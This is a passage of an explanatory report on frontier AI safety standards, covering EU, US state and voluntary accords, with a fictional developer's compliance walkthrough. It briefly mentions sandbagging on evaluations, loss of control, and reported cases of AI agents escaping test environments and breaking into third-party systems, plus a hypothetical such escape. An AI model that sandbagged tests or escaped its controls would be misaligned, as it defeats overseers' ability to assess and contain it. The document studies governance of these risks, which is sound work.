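# How frontier AI safety and security standards are written, and how mature they are

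## What is a frontier AI standard, and what gives it force?

Frontier AI safety and security standards are agreed statements of what developers of the most capable AI models must do to keep those models from causing severe harm. These harms are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over an AI system. The standards also cover model theft, since anyone who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) can run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies, governments, industry groups and standards organizations all write these standards, which differ a good deal in who can change them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

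A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) similarly describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that definition, the class changes with every major release, but lawmakers need a threshold that companies can measure themselves against. Most legislatures have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Maldonado lists the thresholds in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26 operations, and California reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The European Union presumes "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, though a developer can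 rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

Training compute is a usable rough filter for deciding which companies to look at, but a poor measure of danger. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, calls it a workable proxy, while Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for it. When the US government first used the 10^26 figure in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A developer can get much of a large model's ability into a small one by distillation (training the small model to imitate the large one), and newer reasoning models use much of their compute after training, when answering questions. Two equally capable models can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

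The word "standard" has a broad and a narrow sense. The policy researcher Brundage, in his 2025 essay *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, uses it broadly for any detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable systems. ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards organizations, define it more narrowly as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) quotes and adopts this narrow definition because the broad sense covers too many kinds of document to analyze together. Brundage points out that an industry can share a working idea of "safe enough" that no committee has codified, and that a committee can publish a technical standard that sits behind a paywall and that few people read. The broad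 sense is more useful for frontier AI, since most of the documents that developers now work under never went through a standards organization, so "standard" is used broadly here and "technical standard" refers to the narrow sense.

Brundage also separates three things that people often conflate: standards, incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. The evidence can come from a company's own disclosures, from outside assessors, or from whistleblowers, whose silence is some evidence of compliance if they are protected. A field can have one of the three without the others. At the end of 2026, frontier AI has many standards in the broad sense, but the incentives to follow them are more uneven.

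### Five kinds of document

| Kind | Who writes it | How it changes | Force on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The developer | The developer revises it | The company's word |
| Best-practice guidance | A government body, institute or industry group | The author issues a new version | None |
| Code of practice | Drafters whom a public authority convenes under a statute | The authority reopens the text | Voluntary to sign; helps signatories show that they obey the statute |
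| Technical standard | A committee of a standards organization | Formal consensus, then approval | Voluntary |
| Statute | A legislature | Amendment | Binding |

A company framework is a developer's published policy on how it finds, measures and reduces severe risks from its models. It typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Other companies based their frameworks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) objects that since then companies have written and enforced these policies themselves.

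The UK's 2023 document is a good example of guidance. The government published it days before hosting the first AI Safety Summit. It lists nine processes, including model evaluation, security for model weights and monitoring for misuse, but it stated that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", so developers were free to adopt none of them.

Codes of practice and technical standards are harder for an outsider to tell apart, because both are voluntary and contain detailed requirements, but they are produced through different procedures. A standards organization such as ISO develops standards through committees and formal consensus, and can do so on almost any subject. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was written because a statute, the AI Act, called for it. Its Safety and Security chapter (the "EU Code" from here on) details duties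 that the Act states only in general terms.

Statutes are the only kind of standard that is binding on its own. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Its enforcement framework became active only on 2 August 2026, according to another law firm, Slaughter and May. The United States has no federal equivalent, so states have passed their own laws. The most recent is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act requires independent third parties to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026).

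Voluntary accords between companies and governments don't fit neatly into the table. They are closest to company frameworks, but several companies make the same promise at once, with a head of government present. On 21 July 2023, seven developers made such commitments to the Biden administration. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The companies intended the commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

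Three years after the stopgap, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives agreed on another voluntary accord (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no enforcement mechanism. In December, the six signatories agreed that each company would form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

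### How a voluntary text gains force

A standard gains force most directly when a legislature names it in a statute and requires companies to comply with it, which turns a voluntary document into an obligation. Roberts and Ziosi describe this practice as widespread, which makes sense because it gives regulators technical detail without their having to write it. A World Trade Organization agreement also encourages countries to base their technical rules on international standards, with broad exceptions.

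The European Union mostly uses a softer device, the presumption of conformity. Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that conforms to a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding obligations. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organization adopts at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Official Journal of the EU has published the standard's reference. Suppose the Act obliges a developer to assess severe risks but leaves open how. A developer that uses its own method instead of the harmonised standard has to persuade the authorities that the method is adequate. The presumption covers only the obligations that the standard addresses.

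The EU AI Act provides substitutes for harmonised standards, which take time to write. Under Article 55(2), developers of models with systemic risk can rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity under Article 41, in the European Commission's text of the Act. Under a recital (an explanatory paragraph of the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission may also approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. Developers may still show compliance by other adequate means under the same recital, but those who don't follow the code have to make their own case that they comply.

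Private parties can apply pressure too. Brundage lists procurement requirements, investors' checks before large loans and investments, and insurers' criteria, and would like several of these to operate at once so that the system still works if one body is captured. Procurement has worked in other sectors where a few very large buyers demanded certification and their suppliers complied. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that it would work for general-purpose models, because these sell into every sector and no single buyer has that much leverage. The 50 standards experts they interviewed reported that some companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, but that adoption of international AI standards was generally low. Those interviews concerned fairness and bias in language models, so they bear on severe risks only indirectly. If anything, buyers' incentive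 to demand certification looks weaker for severe risks. A bank has its own reasons to avoid buying a biased model, whereas the victims of a biological attack would mostly have no connection to whoever bought the model.

Insurance faces a different obstacle. Insurers can give developers a reason to improve by charging less for safer practices, but only if they can tell which practices are safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says insurers will want standards that are auditable, detailed and current enough to support a decision about risk, even as AI capabilities shift significantly every few months. Insurance may therefore add force to standards that are already good but do little for vague ones. Brundage favors trying it, but is unsure that cyber insurance has been much of a success.

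Courts can also give standards force. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and published standards and common practice are evidence of what that required, though not conclusive evidence. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned them about. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug owners did not yet supply radios. A frontier developer could likewise be held liable even if it followed every custom of its industry.

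There is almost no case law on frontier models. The most prominent suit is a class action against OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, it rests on a California computer-access statute. The plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature does not excuse the company. Congress could make courts address reasonable care more directly. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Under such a duty, even an unenforceable promise like the White House accord might matter, because a plaintiff could cite it as the companies' own view of what prudence required.

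### The five stages of risk management

Most of these documents borrow their structure from risk management, an older discipline with its own international standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. These names are easy to confuse, but the example of a town about to open a swimming pool can illustrate the differences.

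1. **Planning.** The manager settles who will use the pool, which parts of the site to cover and how much risk the town will tolerate. Grazed knees are acceptable; a preventable drowning is not.
2. **Identification.** The manager lists what could hurt people: wet tiles, a dive into the shallow end, the chlorine store.
3. **Analysis.** For each item, the manager works out how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, perhaps from the injury records of other pools.
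4. **Evaluation.** The manager compares the results with the limits from the planning stage. The tiles pass. The shallow end does not.
5. **Mitigation.** The town paints depth markings, bans diving and hires lifeguards, until the risk that remains is within the limits.

The limit in the first stage is a risk acceptance criterion, and every later stage depends on it. Mature industries often state theirs as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

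AI also has risk management standards. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets out how an organization should manage its AI work. According to Ziosi and colleagues, both mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems that do one job, such as ranking job applicants. Applying them to a general-purpose model causes problems at the first stage.

A developer cannot list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, and the uses that matter most for severe risk are the ones it never intended. Ziosi and colleagues judge methods for anticipating misuse to be immature, and find that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. It is also unclear where one organization's part of the system ends and another's begins. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organization identifies its role, such as producer, provider or customer of AI. But a company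 like Google is both producer and provider, and a customer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purposes) begins to resemble a producer. When something goes wrong, it may be hard to tell which organization was responsible for the risk.

The biggest difficulty is the criterion itself, because frontier developers have nothing like the aviation figure. They mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, as a stand-in for risk. These thresholds indicate whether harm is possible but omit most of what determines how likely it is. For example, the chance that someone builds a weapon with a model's help also depends on who is trying, what else they need, and what stands in their way.

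Many developers also measure "marginal risk", the added danger relative to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. Some use human performance, and others use their own previous model or a competitor's current one. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a boiling-frog effect, in which each company shows that its new model is only slightly riskier than the last one on the market, so total risk can climb steadily even though every assessment finds the added risk acceptable.

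The two ISO/IEC standards still have some use because they give a company an orderly process, but they do not supply the limits, misuse scenarios or measurements that a frontier developer would have to add. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), shows the contrast with older fields. Car makers have ISO 26262, and British regulations have required offshore energy operators to produce a safety case since 1992, while frontier AI has voluntary commitments and a growing body of policy research.

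### Four tests of maturity

A requirement can be binding and still be half-formed. Four questions help to separate its maturity from its force:

1. **Is it specific?** Two people with the same facts should agree on whether a company has met it.
2. **Is there a tested method?** Someone should have shown that the prescribed test or safeguard does what it is supposed to do.
3. **Is it widely practiced?** A measure that one company uses may depend on that company's circumstances.
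4. **Can an outsider check it?** The evidence should be good enough to expose careless work or gaming, and someone independent should be able to see it.

The aviation limit does well on all four tests. The 10^26 threshold in the American state laws does well on the first because it is a number, but badly on the second because nobody has shown that it tracks danger. The pledge to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 sets a deadline but specifies little about what the auditor must examine. The voluntary framework for testing frontier models that the White House finalized in August 2026 fails the fourth test outright because the administration had not released it, as CBS News reported the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

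The first two tests can also conflict. In its 2023 guidance, the UK government wanted developers to define risk thresholds so precisely that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too immature for any set of evaluations to catch every risk reliably. A developer could meet the request for precision by basing a threshold on something easy to measure, without improving safety.

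### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 27 October 2023 | UK government publishes *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* |
| 1–2 November 2023 | First AI Safety Summit |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | EU Code published |
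| 2 August 2025 | AI Act rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| March 2026 | New York amends its RAISE Act to match California's definition |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act enforcement framework becomes active |
| August 2026 | White House finalizes its unpublished testing framework |
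| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with leading developers |
| 3 December 2026 | White House publishes the accord's first deadlines |
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for signatories to hire external auditors |

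## What must a developer do about safety before and after release?

Suppose a fictional company called Halden earned $2 billion last year and has trained a general-purpose model, Halden-3, with 3 × 10^26 operations. It plans to release the model in Europe and California on Monday 1 March 2027, and would face real rules in both places. Halden-3 is above the thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California, and Halden's revenue is well above California's threshold of $500 million.

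The EU AI Act itself gives Halden little detail. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and maintain adequate security. The safety chapter of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) expands these duties into ten commitments, each with detailed measures. Its chairs wrote it assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

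Halden does not have to sign the Code, and even following it in full is not "conclusive evidence" that Halden obeys the Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and Nvidia are not on the list. We assume that Halden signs.

### The EU Code before release

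Halden first writes its framework. The framework must be final at least two weeks before release, which means by 15 February, and no later than four weeks after Halden notifies the Commission about the model. Halden then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

The framework describes Halden's risk tiers and the safeguards Halden would need at each one. It also includes a forecast of when a Halden model will pass the highest tier reached so far. Finally, it lists "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training compute, at which staff will run quick tests while the model is still in development. Halden picks the trigger points but has to justify them.

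Next, Halden identifies the risks. Part of this is open-ended: staff go through possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which of them are systemic. But every signatory must consider these four, whatever else it finds:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack, or makes an attack much worse.
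- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of important decision-makers.

For each risk, Halden writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. Their number and level of detail need only be "appropriate", a word used throughout the chapter and defined in the glossary as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". The AI Office can object to sloppy work on this basis, but reasonable people could easily disagree about whether Halden has done enough.

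The analysis stage is more demanding. Staff collect background information from sources such as incident databases and expert interviews, test the model, work out how it could cause harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary places the state of the art at the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so on paper Halden cannot defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use the same one.

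Testers must also try at least as hard as potential misusers would to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. That can mean giving the model tools, extra computing power or further training, and testing a version with few or no safeguards. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The Code gives 20 business days as an adequate testing period for most risks, so Halden's testers would need the model by about 1 February.

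Despite the careful testing, the estimate can be very imprecise. Halden is allowed to give a probability distribution, a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, or just the word "moderate", which would be hard to prove wrong.

Halden also needs outside evaluators who are financially and managerially independent of it, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model released before the Code's publication can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Halden-3 is much more capable than Halden's older models, so this exception does not apply. The second applies if Halden searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds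 nobody qualified. It can then proceed without outside evaluators but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

Halden must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For biology, Halden might set a lower tier at answering laboratory questions as well as a typical PhD biologist. The model might reach the upper tier when novices using it complete laboratory tasks far more often than novices using a search engine. In this example, Halden-3 has reached the lower tier but not the upper one. Halden adds a safety margin to allow for flawed tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that users break, then decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

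If the risks are not acceptable, Halden has to hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This rule is firm, since signatories "will only proceed" if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. But Halden makes that determination itself, using criteria it wrote. A more cautious rival could set its risk tiers lower and keep an identical model off the market, and neither company would clearly be in breach. The Code has no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion figure, but it requires Halden to justify its criteria in writing so that the AI Office can challenge them.

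The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The Code's examples, none of them compulsory, include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, training the model to refuse, and initially limiting access to vetted users. A separate, much more technical list covers protecting the model's weights against theft.

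By release day, Halden gives the AI Office a model report. It explains why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It also contains all evaluation results relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each of those evaluations, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. If the AI Office thinks Halden is acting in good faith, Halden can send a shorter interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later, by 22 March.

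The random samples make it harder for a developer to hide a flawed test. The developer's summary can make the test look fine, but a regulator who reads the transcripts could see, for example, that the model kept failing because of a software bug. The public gets much less information, because Halden has to publish summaries of its framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

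Finally, Halden assigns responsibility for four jobs: managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, checking that it is adequate, and overseeing all of it at board level. The Code describes a structure that counts as compliance, in which the executive who monitors risk, such as a chief risk officer, cannot also run research or product development. Halden must also promote a "healthy risk culture". Suggested evidence of this includes anonymous staff surveys and a record of not retaliating against people who raise concerns.

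### The EU Code after release

Halden's duties continue for as long as the model is on the market. It must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. While Halden-3 is among its most capable models, Halden must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is due in less than a month. It must also review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing.

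The deadlines for serious incidents are the most exact part of the chapter:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

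The reporting period starts when Halden becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to create the duty to report. Halden sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the resolution.

Overall, the Code is precise about documents and dates but much less precise about how much risk is acceptable. For each step, the table shows the documents and dates separately from the level of acceptable risk.

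| Step | Fixed in the text | Left to Halden's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Final two weeks before release; review every 12 months | When to run early tests |
| Identification | Four compulsory risks | Which other risks are systemic; "appropriate" scenarios |
| Analysis | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Which methods are "state-of-the-art"; the form of the estimate |
| Acceptance | Measurable tiers, one not yet reached; no release if the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie; the size of the safety margin |
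| Safeguards | No particular safeguard | What is "sufficiently robust" |
| Model report | Due at release; five samples per evaluation | How strong the case for release must be |
| Responsibility | Four jobs to assign | Who does them, with what resources |
| Incidents | First report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Whether an event is "serious" |

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. A fixed list of tests would become outdated, whereas a duty to use the state of the art gets stricter as testing improves. That argument is weaker for the acceptance decision, because Halden can learn more about what its model can do from better tests, but they don't determine how much risk to the public is tolerable.

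### The same model under California's SB 53

California's law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. Compute used for later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, such as Halden, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above the revenue threshold in the previous calendar year.

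The law covers a narrower set of harms than the EU Code. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition does not include large-scale manipulation, the EU Code's fourth compulsory risk.

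Halden must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of third-party assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or name any tests. In principle, Halden could choose thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years and still meet the requirement to describe its approach.

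But Halden then has to comply with whatever it publishes, because under SB 53 a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. Unfortunately, this makes clear promises riskier for a company than vague ones. The state's lawyers can check whether a company kept a promise to stop training at a stated test score, but they have almost no way to check whether it kept a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Halden can also change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

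When Halden releases Halden-3, it publishes a transparency report, which can be part of a longer document such as a system card (the technical report that usually accompanies a new model). Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators can say so. Halden also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

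Halden has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy Halden-3 without Halden having to report it to the state. Under the EU Code, Halden would have five days to report the same theft.

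Something similar holds for a model that breaks into other people's computers. Suppose that in June 2027 a Halden-3 agent escapes its test environment and enters a shipping company's servers without hurting anyone. In Europe this would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California it would be reportable only if the model had also deceived Halden to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk, or if it had caused catastrophic harm. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered third-party systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. These are the most common publicly known serious incidents, and a law meant to give early warning could miss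 many of them.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of Halden's annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

Whistleblower protections may matter more than the fines. Halden cannot use a contract to stop employees who work on critical safety risks from telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and it cannot retaliate against those who do. It must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Because much of SB 53 depends on what a company chooses to disclose, employees are one of the few independent sources of evidence about whether the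 disclosures are true.

New York and Illinois add duties of their own. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 signing announcement. Illinois requires Halden to get the yearly audit, whereas California only requires it to explain how it approaches outside assessment. In September, the legislators behind the three laws called the recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

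### What company frameworks usually contain

SB 53 makes Halden write a framework but leaves most of its content open, so Halden would probably begin by looking at what other companies have written. The best comparison is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Twenty companies had promised to publish one under commitments that began at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, METR found 12, and it counted how many contained each of nine elements:

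| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updates | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 |

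In a typical framework, the company first describes a threat, such as a terrorist group using the model to make a pathogen. It then sets a threshold at the point where the model would significantly help carry out the threat, and tests whether the model has reached it. OpenAI's framework has two levels: a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, because it could be dangerous inside the company.

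Elicitation is the weakest element in the table, and the rest of a framework depends on it. If testers don't try hard to bring out what a model can do, they can conclude that it is below a threshold when it is well above. Five of the 12 frameworks, including xAI's and Nvidia's, had no commitment on elicitation. The EU Code makes it compulsory for signatories, so when xAI signed the safety chapter, it took on a duty that was missing from its own framework.

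Most of the thresholds are matters of judgment. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons depended on whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's depended on "meaningful" help for novices compared with the tools available in 2021, whereas Google DeepMind compared its models with a world without generative AI. Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. xAI and Magic, a coding startup, relied more on numerical benchmarks. These are easier to check, but they are often only loosely linked to the real danger, which limits how informative the scores are.

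The companies' frameworks don't cover the same risks. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research come up most often. Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, not loss of control. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed manipulation as a risk category, so most signatories of the EU Code have had to consider a risk that their own frameworks left out.

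At the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment. The lack of conditions for halting development matters for a company whose own staff use its models heavily, because a model can be stolen or escape human control even if it is never released. Companies revise their frameworks often, so these details may have changed.

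### The promises of autumn 2026

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is less detailed than most of these frameworks, but in one respect it is more demanding. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, and it is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that "super intelligence" here is just President Trump's preferred term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page text, which calls for four layers of control:

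1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep the model from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
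4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Banks use a similar arrangement, and the layers roughly match the four jobs in the EU Code. The accord is stricter on the third layer because it calls for an outside auditor in every case, while under the Code Halden could satisfy the measure on responsibility with outside assurance "as appropriate". The outside auditor is a real addition for Meta and Nvidia, which have not signed the Code.

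The accord has no capability thresholds and no rule about when a company must hold a model back. An auditor could confirm that every control works as designed, even if the company designed it to tolerate too much risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually fill the gap. According to Mascellino, they also allow in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

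The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The alerts could still be useful, because incident reports under the EU Code and SB 53 go to regulators, and another developer whose model has the same weakness may never hear of them.

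Another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, followed in early December. The Ditchley Foundation drafted it after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories of its ten principles for "responsible development". Halden could sign all three documents without changing much about Halden-3, though it would have to hire an auditor.

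### What the EU can enforce now

On paper, the EU has much stronger powers than any of these accords provide. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own tests and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Halden's maximum fine would be about $60 million, or 60 times California's maximum for a single violation. As a last resort, the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, which would cost a large developer far more than the fine.

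The Commission enforces the Act directly and the Code only indirectly. If Halden signs the Code and then skips an evaluation, its offence is failing to assess systemic risk as Article 55 requires, and the broken commitment is evidence of that failure. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta has, therefore avoids the detailed measures but can still face the same fines.

Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission. Halden-3 is too new to qualify for this extra time. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the powers over general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the package also gave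 the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on their developer's own model, as most of the big chatbots are.

How strictly the AI Office will enforce these duties is less certain. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical compliance dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. There is a good argument for this approach while so many duties depend on judgment, since a regulator that fined Halden over the meaning of "appropriate" would face a long court case. But a dialogue works only if the regulator's staff understand the model about as well as the developer's do.

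That will take more people. When the Code came out, its chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit much more aggressively. A later study by the think tank Pour Demain also found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

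The table below compares the duties and promises of a company in Halden's position. The EU Code is in the "promised" column because signing it is voluntary.

| Measure | Required by law | Promised by signatories | Usual in company frameworks (end of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce severe risks | EU AI Act | EU Code: detailed steps; White House accord: internal controls | Deployment safeguards in 12 of 12 |
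| Set capability thresholds | California: describe them publicly | EU Code: measurable tiers | 9 of 12 |
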